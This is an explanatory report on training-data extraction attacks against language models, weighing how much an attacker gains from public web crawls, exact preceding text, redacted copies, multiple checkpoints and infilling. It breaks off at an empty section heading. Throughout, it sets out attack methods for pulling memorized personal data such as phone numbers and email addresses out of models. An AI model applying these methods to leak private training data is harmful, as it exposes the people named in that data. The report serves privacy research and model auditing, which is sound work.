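# Attackers' Prior Knowledge of Training Data: Do Public Web Crawls Make Extraction Attacks Realistic?

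## What is a training-data extraction attack, and where does prior knowledge enter it?

A training-data extraction attack is an attempt to make a language model reproduce text from its training data. The attacker prompts the model and searches its replies for passages copied from that data, some of which may be private or copyrighted. In a well-known case described in Google Research's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, a prompt beginning "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg..." led GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output a real person's full name, phone number, email address and physical address.

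To repeat this, an attacker needs a prompt that works and a way to check that the address in the reply is real. Both are easier for an attacker who already has part of the training data. The usual laboratory test assumes the attacker knows a lot, since it prompts the model with the exact words that came before the hidden text. Researchers disagree about how closely this resembles a real attack, and much of the disagreement is about public sources of training text such as Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages.

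### How a model comes to memorize text

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. It works one token at a time, so the probability of a whole passage is a product:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

During training, the developers run the corpus through the model and adjust its parameters to lower a loss, which is the negative logarithm of this product. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the token that comes next in the corpus. To generate text, the model picks a next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

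Suppose the training corpus contains an email with this invented ending: "The replacement chairs will reach you on Thursday. Kind regards, Marta Quillon, Facilities, Larkmoor Dental Supply, Tel. 555-0142." Most of what a model can learn from it is general, for instance that digits tend to follow "Tel." But the loss falls a little further if the model also gives a high probability to 555-0142 after these exact words. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that the "optimal" solution to the training task is to memorize which token follows every prefix in the corpus.

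Large models come nowhere near that. Their average loss on training text is almost the same as on fresh text. But a model can memorize certain passages even if its loss on the rest is close to its loss on new text, so many people were wrong to conclude from the average that large models leak nothing. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that larger models memorize two to five times more than smaller ones of the same family, and that passages repeated often in the corpus are more likely to be extracted. An email signature is a likely candidate, since its owner attaches it to every message.

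Not everything a model retains counts as a leak. GPT-2 completes "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA" with 94107, a correct zip code for the city that it could have learned from many documents. Marta Quillon's number would count as a leak because few documents contain it and general knowledge wouldn't produce it.

### Two definitions and a fifty-token test

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gives two definitions that later papers have adopted. Let Gen be the model's generation routine, and let [p ‖ x] be a training passage consisting of a prefix p followed by a suffix x.

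- The suffix x is *discoverably memorized* if Gen(p) = x.
- A training example x is *extractably memorized* if an adversary without access to the corpus can construct a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x.

Discoverable and extractable memorization use the same equation and differ only in where the prompt p comes from. To test for discoverable memorization of the email, a researcher copies everything up to "Tel." from the corpus and checks whether the model continues with 555-0142. For extractable memorization, any prompt that produces the number counts, but an outsider has to come up with it.

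The word "extractable" has more than one meaning in the literature. The 2022 paper by Carlini and colleagues calls a string "extractable with k tokens of context" when its true prefix of length k produces it, which is discoverable memorization under the definitions above. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model must give the text a higher probability than it gives to comparable text from outside the corpus, and that the text must be nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of queries. Unlike the 2023 definition, which limits what the attacker knows, this one limits the number of queries and allows prompting with the true prefix, as the paper's experiments on books do. In the paper's comparison, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would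 come out word for word within 100,000 queries.

In the standard experiment, the researcher draws passages from the training corpus, prompts the model with a 50-token prefix from each (about 25 English words), and counts a success when greedy decoding returns the next 50 tokens exactly. The extraction rate is the share of successes. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) still describes prompting with the true prefix as the typical protocol.

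Requiring a long suffix guards against coincidental matches. Nasr and colleagues compared the largest training corpora they used with news articles written later, and found no shared text longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations. To be safe, they set the threshold at 50. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues later tested the effect of suffix length on OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus. They gave it the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from after its training ended. With 10-token suffixes, the model exactly completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so predictable text could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

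Requiring an exact match also has drawbacks. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) shows a model completing a sentence of *The Great Gatsby* correctly except for an ellipsis where the book has a full stop. The standard test counts this as a failure. A phone number is also much shorter than 50 tokens, so studies of personal data need another criterion. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) counts a hit when the right detail appears anywhere in the first 100 tokens of the reply.

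### What prior knowledge is good for

Nasr and colleagues name two problems that held back earlier attacks: designing prompts that bring out memorized text and telling whether an output is training data. Prior knowledge of the corpus helps with each problem separately.

The second problem is that an attacker may not be able to tell whether the model's output is real. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) observes that a model asked to continue "please send an email to" will almost always write something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists. The same goes for phone numbers. If the model answers 555-0142, a researcher with the corpus can confirm that this is Marta Quillon's number, but an attacker without it sees only a plausible number. The attacker can search the web for the number, dial it, or try membership inference, a test of whether a given text was in the corpus,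 but each of these takes effort. The 2024 version of More, Ganesh and Farnadi's paper acknowledges that the researchers check each extraction against the true text, while a real adversary would have to spend effort on verification.

The laboratory test uses the training corpus both to write the prompt and to check the model's output. An attacker who somehow has the true prefix can write the same prompt but can't check the output against the corpus.

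Before Nasr and colleagues' work, attacks had recovered far less training text than laboratory tests suggested was possible. The attack on GPT-2 had confirmed about 600 memorized passages from 40 gigabytes of training text, whereas tests with true prefixes suggested that many models memorize roughly 1% of their corpora. Either true prefixes were much better prompts, or the attacks had been extracting a lot of training text that nobody could verify. Nasr and colleagues tried ordinary prompts on open models whose corpora they could search, and concluded that the second explanation was mostly right. This suggests that prior knowledge matters more for verifying outputs than for prompting the model when the goal is to extract as much training text as possible, but it leaves open whether an outsider could extract one chosen phone number.

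An untargeted attack can recover any training text, while a targeted attack must recover a particular piece, such as Marta Quillon's number. Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), a public competition, used targeted attacks. Contestants received 50-token prefixes from the Pile, a large public training corpus, and had to recover the 50-token suffixes from a model trained on it. The organisers chose targeted attacks because they considered them more important for security and easier to evaluate, since scoring an untargeted attack means searching more than 800 gigabytes of text for each output. But evaluation is easier only for someone who has the answers. An attacker without them must judge which guesses are right, and the contest recreated part of this difficulty by requiring contestants to rank their guesses by confidence and stopping scoring at the hundredth mistake.

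More and colleagues pair discoverable memorization with targeted attacks and extractable memorization with untargeted ones. This pairing matches common practice but has exceptions. For example, an attacker who knows only a name can prompt a model with "Marta Quillon's phone number is", which is a targeted attack that requires no text from the training data. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) tests both an attacker who knows almost nothing beyond the person's name and one who has some of the text that precedes the personal detail in the training data.

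### A ladder of knowledge

Studies can be roughly ranked by how much of the corpus they assume the attacker has. Knowledge about the target person, such as a name, is separate and can be combined with any of these assumptions.

An attacker with no prior knowledge can only give the model an empty prompt. The output could in principle include Marta Quillon's email, but the attacker has no way to steer the model towards it. Knowing only what an email looks like adds little. *On the Privacy of LLMs* tested this level of knowledge by prompting the open model GPT-J-6B 5,000 times with an email header whose sender, recipient and subject lines were all empty. The replies still contained on average 374 distinct addresses that occur in the model's training data. These addresses came from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company.

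At the next level of prior knowledge, the attacker has text of the same general kind as the corpus, and any web page may do. Nasr and colleagues took five-token prompts from Wikipedia. An attacker looking for email signatures could collect business emails from elsewhere and prompt the model with thousands of closing lines like "Kind regards, Facilities Manager". The model might return many signatures, perhaps including Marta Quillon's, but the attacker would still have to separate real signatures from invented ones.

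The next kind of prior knowledge is other records from the same corpus. An attacker who has messages by Marta Quillon's colleagues, including their phone numbers, can see how the firm lays out its signatures and put examples in the prompt. The attacker can also test the model on the known numbers to learn how far to trust its replies. *Ethicist* (Zhang, Wen and Huang, 2023) uses 12,600 known pairs of prefix and suffix to train a "soft prompt", a string of numerical vectors that goes in front of the ordinary prompt. It leaves the model unchanged and tunes the vectors until known prefixes yield their known suffixes more readily. This requires access to the model's inner workings, and the attacker in the paper also has the true prefix of each target, so the method combines two kinds of prior knowledge. Other records can also make it possible to get a number right without memorization. If the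 colleagues' numbers are 555-0140 and 555-0141, the model could guess 555-0142 from the pattern.

An attacker with a redacted copy of the target document knows even more. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who sees training text after software has replaced the personal details with blanks. It distinguishes reconstruction, in which the attacker must produce the missing detail, from inference, in which the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right one. For inference, the attacker could put each number on Larkmoor's switchboard into the gap and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the resulting texts.

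A redacted copy also shows the text after the missing phone number, but redaction software would blank out other details too, leaving "Kind regards, (blank), Facilities, (blank), Tel. (blank)". Broken prompts like this work badly. More and colleagues found that masking or deleting a few random tokens in a true prefix significantly lowered the extraction rate. If only the phone number were missing, the attacker would in effect already be at the top of the ladder.

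There the attacker has the exact preceding text: the chairs, the regards, the name, the employer and "Tel." The standard test for discoverable memorization assumes this level of access. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) treats partial access to the training data as a worst case and includes a variant that adds the first character of the hidden detail to the prompt, which in this example would be the digit 5.

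Researchers disagree about how much prior knowledge a real attacker would have. Zhang and colleagues call it reasonable to assume that an attacker holds some training pairs, because large training corpora generally contain public data such as Common Crawl. If Marta Quillon's email is on an archived web page, anyone can download the words that lead up to her number. But the number is on the same page, and Google Research had to ask its contestants not to cheat by looking up the prefixes in the Pile or on the web and copying the answers. Other researchers see the stronger assumptions about prior knowledge as convenient for experiments rather than realistic. *Amplifying Training Data Exposure through Fine-Tuning with Pseudo-Labeled Memberships* (2024) rejects targeted prompts as "not realistic" because they require prior knowledge of the training data. Carlini and colleagues present their 2022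 measurements, which rest on true prefixes, as a worst case and a tool for auditing models. They expect that an adversary who needed an exact 100-token prompt would probably be unable to carry out the attack in practice.

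## How much of a model's training data can an outsider obtain?

Common Crawl is free to download, and most large training corpora draw on it. An outsider can therefore obtain much of the text used to train many language models, but usually can't tell which pages were used. Developers discard most of the crawl, add material from other sources and rarely publish the resulting corpus. An outsider can download the corpus itself for only a few open models.

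### What Common Crawl captures

Common Crawl has operated since 2007 and now publishes a new crawl about once a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, which the crawler gathered in two weeks. About 0.7 billion of the addresses had not appeared in any earlier crawl. The raw files take up about 85 tebibytes when compressed, but the extracted plain text takes up only 5.84 tebibytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

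An attacker can find a particular site without downloading the whole crawl. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, hosts a copy with an index of more than 2 billion pages that anyone can query from a laptop. Each row gives a page's host, its language and a pointer to its contents. An attacker interested in Larkmoor Dental Supply could list every captured page on the firm's website and fetch each one. But the index doesn't cover the words on the pages, so finding every mention of Marta Quillon would require scanning the pages' text.

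Each crawl is a small sample of the web. Common Crawl (2025) put its "frontier", the stock of addresses from which it picks pages to visit, at over 1 trillion, roughly 500 times what one monthly crawl collects. When Allison (2025) asked in *CC as % of the web?* what share of the open web the archive covers, Henry Thompson answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places", arguing that the open web no longer has a limit. Well-connected sites are more likely to be crawled than these figures suggest. Burns, who works for Common Crawl, explains that the crawler sets its priorities by harmonic centrality, which is higher for sites that can be reached from the rest of the web in fewer links, so a small dental supplier would probably rank low.

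A page that is missing from the latest crawl may still be in an older one. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change. Three of its engineers also found that a model with a persistent core of domains and a shifting outer shell fits the archive better than a model with a single coverage rate. An attacker looking for one obscure page might have to search many years of crawls.

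Common Crawl's chief technology officer, Greg Lindahl, wrote in reply to Nayak's *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions* (2025) that the crawler doesn't log in to sites or send cookies, and that it obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site lists what crawlers may visit. Marta Quillon's email would therefore enter the archive only if someone had put it on an open page. Some paywalled articles do get in, because certain paywalls send the full text to every visitor and hide it with a script, which the crawler doesn't run.

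### What a removal request does

Site owners can ask Common Crawl to remove their pages. According to Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), the organisation can't edit published archive files without breaking their integrity, so it filters the affected addresses from later crawls and hides them in its public search tools.

That statement was a response to an investigation by Alex Reisner in The Atlantic. Reisner found that none of the archive's content files appeared to have changed since 2016, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. A search for nytimes.com returned "no captures" for every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained New York Times articles. Searches for more than 1,000 other domains also gave false results. Common Crawl denies deceiving publishers and says that an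 empty result reflects how it generates the index. A trade body that represents many large American publishers has since sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter, according to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026).

The two accounts disagree about the organisation's honesty, but both imply that old pages stay in the bulk files after the index stops listing them. A removal request hides a page from people who use the search tool, but someone who downloads and scans the files can still find it.

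### From crawl to corpus

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes in detail how the non-profit Ai2 turned Common Crawl into the training corpus for its Olmo 3 models. Suppose Larkmoor had posted Marta Quillon's email on a public page in 2023 and Common Crawl had captured the page. It would then have gone through the steps the paper describes.

The developers took 104 Common Crawl releases, up to the end of 2024, and extracted the text from the HTML. They dropped documents that were too short or too long, which might well exclude a three-line email. They also dropped spam and adult sites, pages with too many symbols or too much repetition, and anything a classifier didn't label as English.

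The developers then deduplicated the documents that passed. They first removed exact copies, which made up two thirds of the remaining documents, partly because the crawler often revisits the same sites. Next, they looked for near-copies and kept only the latest capture from each group. Finally, they cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, leaving at least one copy of each.

Marta Quillon's signature could easily survive deduplication because it is well under 500 bytes long. If fifty different messages on the site ended with it, the procedure would leave all fifty copies in place, except any that sat between two longer repeated passages. Models memorize repeated text most readily, so deduplication may protect her less than its effect on the document count suggests.

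| Stage | Web documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After filtering | about 38.7 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The developers sorted 9.7 billion documents into 24 topics, scored each document for quality and drew more heavily on the better groups for the final mix. The quality classifier was trained partly on chatbot conversations as examples of good text, so a note about replacement chairs would probably score low.

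The final mix has about 1.2% as many documents as the developers started with. This figure overstates how selective they were, because many of the original documents were repeat captures of the same page. The final mix is about a quarter of the 12.8 billion documents left after exact copies were removed. Web pages supplied 76% of the tokens in the mix. Most of the rest came from academic PDFs, which Ai2 collected with its own crawler and filtered to remove documents containing personal data.

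Someone who had all 104 crawls but not Ai2's list would know only that a given page might be in the corpus. Another developer would have selected different pages. The small models in *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) draw on three published corpora that all derive from Common Crawl, including the web part of Olmo 3's. The developers removed 11.6% of their pool's tokens as duplicates, mostly overlap between those three corpora, then chose documents by their estimated effect on the skills they wanted the model to have. An outsider would need the same scoring models and thresholds to repeat that selection.

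Even an attacker who guesses the right page may not have the right prefix. Programs that extract text from web pages differ in how they treat menus, line breaks and captions, so the attacker's copy may differ slightly from the text in the corpus. Small changes to a true prefix can significantly lower the extraction rate, as More and colleagues found.

### Open, partly described and secret corpora

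Some developers publish the whole training corpus. Nasr and colleagues tested nine models with public corpora, including the Pythia family, which are research models trained on the Pile. The multilingual mGPT models were trained on mC4, a public corpus filtered from Common Crawl. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected passages from mC4 in 32 languages that contain one person's name, an email address and a phone number. They also saved the 100 tokens before each address or number to use as prefixes.

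They didn't need mGPT to find these details, and an attacker wouldn't either, since anyone can search the public corpus for Marta Quillon's name. Open models are useful for measuring extraction, but an attacker gains little by extracting data from one.

The same holds outside ordinary text. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences. Its public corpus, OpenGenome2, contains more than 8.8 trillion nucleotides from public biological databases. They assumed an attacker with no access to the corpus, but in their experiment they took prompts from one part of the training data and checked the outputs against another.

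Even with a published corpus, an outsider may not know exactly what a particular model was trained on. *Olmo 3* describes the released mixes as reconstructions of the data sampled during training. The larger Olmo 3 model also stopped at 5.5 trillion of a planned 5.93 trillion tokens, so about 7% of the planned tokens went unused. Models with the same published corpus can also differ in how often they were trained on a given page. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that in the previous generation, OLMo 2, the 7-billion-parameter model went through its corpus once, the 13-billion one 1.2 times and the 32-billion one 1.5 times.

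Other developers name their sources but keep the corpus private. Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3, according to the New York Times lawsuit that Tobitt cites, but OpenAI never released the filtered text. Nasr and colleagues call LLaMA and Falcon "semi-open" because anyone can download the models but not their complete corpora. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reports that most models advertised as open source come with their weights, the numerical parameters, while the datasets and training process stay private.

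An outsider can put together a substitute for such a corpus. PPC Land counts more than 50 datasets derived from Common Crawl, in addition to well-known ones such as C4, FineWeb and DCLM, and reports tens of millions of downloads. The substitute probably shares many pages with the real corpus, but the attacker can't tell which ones.

Developers of the leading commercial models disclose little more than the categories of data they train on. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, lists public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, material from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, lists public internet data, data obtained through partners, and data provided or generated by users, human trainers and researchers. Neither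 document gives proportions. Nasr and colleagues presume that companies keep their corpora secret to hide their collection methods and any private, user-specific or licensed material.

Some of the trade in training data becomes public only through lawsuits. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that the New York Times and a group of regional newspapers accuse Brave Software, a web browser and search engine company, of selling scraped news to leading AI developers as training data.

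Common Crawl helps little with the non-public categories. If Marta Quillon had pasted her email into a chatbot and the developer had trained on the conversation, no public archive would contain the words before her number. Public archives also lack the dialogues that contractors write for a developer. When a developer trains on synthetic data made by having a model rewrite web pages, the wording on the original page is no longer the true prefix.

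### Searching a corpus and guessing at a hidden one

An outsider who obtains trillions of tokens also needs a fast way to search them. Nasr and colleagues used a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the section of the list it has to search. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues (2024) built infini-gram, a public search engine for several open corpora, on the same principle.

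In April 2025, Ai2 (2025) added OlmoTrace to its online demo of the Olmo models. The tool shows in real time which training documents contain the same wording as a model's reply. It uses infini-gram, so it matches phrases regardless of topic. When the programmer Willison asked for information about himself, the model made false claims about his career, and the documents OlmoTrace highlighted were all unrelated to him. An attacker who searches a corpus for an exact name or phone number wouldn't have this problem.

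When a developer keeps its corpus secret, an outsider has to work from what the developer does release, such as the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build it with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The list of merges therefore shows which pair was most frequent at each step. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase et al., 2024) uses this list to estimate how much of the tokenizer's training data belonged to each category, such as English, Chinese or computer code.

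Let αᵢ be the unknown share of category i, and let cᵢ,ₜ(p) be how often the pair p occurs in sample text of that category just before merge t. If the tokenizer merged the pair mₜ at that step, then for every other pair p

Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ,ₜ(mₜ) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ,ₜ(p).

Each merge adds more constraints of this kind, and together they narrow down the possible shares. Because the sample text only approximates the real data, the method finds the shares that violate the constraints least. Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39% of the data used to train the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o was in languages other than English.

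This shows an attacker which kinds of text to collect, but gives no information about individual pages. The tokenizer may also have been trained on different data from the model. Olmo 3's tokenizer, for example, derives from one of OpenAI's, so the method would reveal more about OpenAI's data than about Ai2's.

John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, try to pick out individual documents. They compare a model's weights before and after a round of further training, then search public text for documents that would push the weights in the same direction. In one test, which involved sorting news stories by topic, a model trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real training data. The selected text was a good substitute for the real data, but not necessarily the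 same text. The method also needs both sets of weights, so it can't be used on chatbots whose developers keep the weights private.

Disclosure laws could give outsiders more information about training data. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Under the template, providers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content, with a lighter rule for small companies. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a high-level summary that covers the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information.

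Neither law requires a list of individual pages. A summary that names Common Crawl confirms what an attacker would already assume. Larkmoor's website could easily fall outside the top tenth of domains, and even if it were listed, the attacker wouldn't know which of its pages remained after filtering.

Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they train on. Joe Mullin, writing for Techdirt in June 2026, argues that compliance is practically impossible because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works and some owners register a work without depositing a copy that the public can see.

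### Blocked crawlers and opt-outs

Site owners can limit what outsiders obtain by blocking crawlers. Common Crawl's *CCBot* explains that a site can bar its crawler, CCBot, from every page by adding two lines to its robots.txt file. PPC Land reported in November 2025 that the 1,000 largest websites blocked CCBot more widely than any other scraper, including OpenAI's. Some sites block it unintentionally because many content delivery networks and firewalls now block such crawlers by default, as Burns points out.

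Publishers have also begun to restrict other archives. Nieman Lab, as quoted by Techdirt, counted more than 340 local American news sites that limit access by the Internet Archive, a non-profit that preserves old web pages. Major publishers that limited its access earlier in 2026 feared that AI companies would take training data from the archive.

It isn't clear how much blocking has shrunk Common Crawl. Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 2.61 billion pages from 47 million hosts. The August 2026 crawl had 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. But the number of new addresses hardly changed, and Common Crawl attributes fluctuations in size to the supply of starting addresses, its policy on revisiting pages and operating problems. Blocking also doesn't remove pages captured earlier. If Larkmoor had blocked CCBot in 2024, the 2023 copy of Marta Quillon's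 email would still be in the archive.

Opt-outs can also widen the gap between the public archive and a model's corpus. Developers run their own crawlers, and a site can admit Common Crawl's CCBot while refusing OpenAI's GPTBot. The site's pages are then in the archive, but OpenAI trained on them only if it took them from there. In a submission to the British government, Common Crawl argued that whoever trains on the data should be responsible for applying opt-outs, rather than the archives. It publishes a registry of the legal requests it has received so that users of its data know about them, and one entry covers more than 900 news sites. A developer that respects the registry will have removed pages that an attacker can still download.

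A publisher may block CCBot but license its articles to an AI company, whose model then trains on text that recent public crawls lack. An attacker who wanted the exact wording would have to copy it from the publisher's site, which might require a paid subscription.

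## How much does holding the exact preceding text help?

Prompting a model with the exact text that precedes a passage is an effective way to extract the passage, and longer prompts of this kind work better. The benefit depends heavily on the model and the passage, and small errors in the attacker's copy can remove much of it.

### Prefix length, model size and repetition

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues measured how prefix length affects extraction from GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. They took passages of up to 500 tokens, prompted the model with everything except the last 50 tokens, and checked whether it reproduced those 50 exactly. The largest model succeeded for 33% of the passages with a 50-token prefix and for 65% with a 450-token prefix.

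A longer prefix helps because it is more specific. Far fewer emails contain "Facilities, Larkmoor Dental Supply" than "Kind regards". Marta Quillon's whole email is shorter than 50 tokens, though, so an attacker who wanted a 450-token prefix would also need the text before it on the page.

The percentages are high partly because the researchers overrepresented repeated text, which is too rare in a random sample to study. They grouped passages by number of copies, up to several hundred, and took the same number of passages from each group. In a random sample, the largest model completed only 7% of 1,000-token passages, and the smallest 4%. A GPT-2 model trained on different data completed 2%, so some of these endings were easy to guess.

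On the weighted sample, a tenfold increase in model size raised the extraction rate by 19 percentage points. The rate also rose steadily with the number of times a passage was repeated. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, removing duplicates before training lowered the extraction rate from 3.6% to 1.2%. For passages with more than about 100 copies, deduplication made no difference, perhaps because it missed some of the near-copies.

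Repetition can also lead an attacker to the wrong document. Among passages with 100 copies, the model's continuation matched the true suffix in 15.8% of cases but appeared somewhere in the corpus in 32.6%. An attacker who wanted Marta Quillon's number could get a colleague's instead, copied correctly from another email with the same opening.

### Trying many prompts and models

More and colleagues studied what an attacker gains by trying several prompts and several models instead of one of each. They mainly used five Pythia models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and repeated some tests on OLMo 7B, an early Ai2 model. The developers of both model families published the training corpus, the order of the training data, and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

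The researchers drew 100,000 passages at random from the text used in Pythia's first 100,000 training steps. They tested only checkpoints from that point on, so every model had already been trained on every passage. They cut each 2,049-token passage in the middle and prompted the model with up to 500 tokens from just before the cut. The target was always the 50 tokens after the cut, so it stayed the same when the prompt length changed. By default, they used a 50-token prompt, the 6.9-billion-parameter model and the checkpoint from step 140,000. They counted only exact matches.

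Longer prompts, larger models and later checkpoints all gave higher extraction rates on average. But some passages came out only with a shorter prompt, a smaller model or an earlier checkpoint. More and colleagues call this "churn", and they define a composite measure to capture what an attacker could gain from it. Let Gen₁, Gen₂, … be the available models and F₁, F₂, … the ways of changing the prompt. A passage with prefix p and suffix x counts as extracted if

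Genᵢ(Fⱼ(p)) = x for at least one pair (i, j).

Suppose 50-token prompts recover passages A and B, and 300-token prompts recover B, C and D. The longer prompts have the higher extraction rate, but an attacker who tries both lengths recovers all four passages.

Using several prompt lengths recovered more than the longest prompt did alone. Using several checkpoints had the largest effect of any single kind of variation, raising the extraction rate to more than 1.5 times that of any one checkpoint. Combining two kinds of variation, such as prompt length and checkpoint, raised the rate to two to three times that of the default setup and 1.5 to 2 times that of either kind alone. Adding the third kind, model size, raised the rate again but by less. In the journal version, More and colleagues summarise the overall gain as a doubling.

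The rate grows this much because each passage gets many attempts. The OLMo test used 110 combinations of ten prompt lengths and eleven checkpoints. A passage that the model can almost reproduce may fail under most of them, but a single success counts as extraction. By construction, the composite rate can't be lower than the best single rate, so some increase was inevitable. More and colleagues reply that extra attempts don't make everything extractable, citing earlier work in which even optimized prompts failed to extract text that the model hadn't memorized.

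A more serious problem for the attacker is that up to 109 of those 110 outputs may be wrong, and only someone with the corpus can easily identify the right one. Attackers also rarely have checkpoints from a single training run, although More and colleagues argue that commercial developers provide something similar by releasing models in several sizes and updating them regularly.

Deduplication lowered the extraction rates but left the pattern unchanged. With all the variations combined, the Pythia models trained on a deduplicated Pile yielded about as much training text as the standard models did under the single setting that extracted the most. When the researchers asked for 500 tokens instead of 50 and accepted outputs 95% similar to the original, the extraction rate was twice as high as with exact matching.

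They also compared single and combined attacks in four case studies. In the one on potential copyright violations, the combined attack produced up to 20% more long overlaps with the training text. The others included tests on personal data and closed models.

### When the attacker's copy is slightly wrong

More et al. recovered far fewer passages when they masked or removed a few tokens of the prompt, although they recovered some passages only with these altered prompts. Putting random digits or letters in front of an intact prompt reduced recovery less, so an unbroken stretch of training text seems to matter most.

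The experiments didn't use real web copies, but they suggest which differences would matter. Suppose the attacker's copy of Larkmoor's page begins with a navigation menu that the developer's software removed. The menu resembles the random text in front of the prompt, and the attacker can cut it off. A missing line break between "Kind regards," and "Marta Quillon" is probably worse, because it falls inside the prompt and can change how the tokenizer splits the words around it. The attacker could start the prompt after that point, but a shorter prompt usually works less well.

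The attacker could also try the likely variants, for example with and without the line break. This takes little work for one email, but each variant produces another phone number to check, so it could become a lot of work for thousands of pages with unknown differences.

Even an exact copy of the text may help an attacker little if the model's training corpus differs from the one the attacker expects. Carlini and colleagues tested Meta's OPT models, whose deduplicated corpus partly overlapped with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model completed a smaller share of Pile passages than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. The researchers didn't have OPT's corpus, so they couldn't tell whether careful curation or the different mix of data was responsible.

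### Searching for a better prompt

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) found that searching for a better prompt than the original text took hundreds of times more queries than using that text, and the resulting prompt barely outperformed an ordinary 50-token prefix. The test used 200 passages from the Enron emails and a fine-tuned GPT-2 model. The search started from the original 100-token prefix and revised it over 72 rounds to bring the model's output closer to the true suffix.

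The best prompt was all the text before the suffix, though in most tests it did only slightly better than the last 100 tokens of that text. Liu and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a limited budget would do better to send the 100-token prefix repeatedly than to spend that budget on a search.

The result comes from one small model, so a search might help more on other models. But this kind of search has to compare each output with the true suffix, so the attacker must already have the text they are trying to extract. A developer can use it to check for leaks, but it doesn't help someone find an unknown phone number.

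### Text on both sides of a gap

Ordinary language models write from left to right, so they can't directly use text that comes after a gap. Diffusion language models take a passage with some tokens masked and fill in the blanks over several steps, in any order, using the text on both sides.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* tests two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Their original training data isn't public, so the researchers fine-tuned the models on chosen text for five passes and then tried to extract that text. The results therefore don't show how much of the models' original web data could be extracted.

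In one test, LLaDA-8B was given 50 tokens of each 100-token passage and had to restore the rest. It restored 0.18% of the passages exactly when given the first 50 tokens, and 0.41% when given the first 25 and the last 25. When the 50 tokens were scattered at random, it got 56% of the missing tokens right but restored only 0.37% of the passages in full.

Redacted emails gave much higher rates. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 10,000 Enron messages and then masked only the email address or phone number they wanted to recover. LLaDA-8B restored 40.5% of the addresses exactly, compared with 16.3% when it saw only the text before the address. Without the fine-tuning it restored 1.4%, so the model could guess few of the addresses from context alone.

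LLaMA-2-7B, a left-to-right model of similar size, recovered 35.9% of the addresses from the preceding text alone. To make indirect use of the following text, the researchers had the model generate 16 candidates, appended the following text to each, and kept the candidate that made the whole passage most probable. This raised its rate to 49.9%, so the diffusion model had no overall advantage.

The test favored the attacker because only one detail was missing and the number of masks revealed its length in tokens. A real redacted copy would have more gaps, and a label such as "(blank)" wouldn't reveal the length of Marta Quillon's number.

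### How many queries it takes

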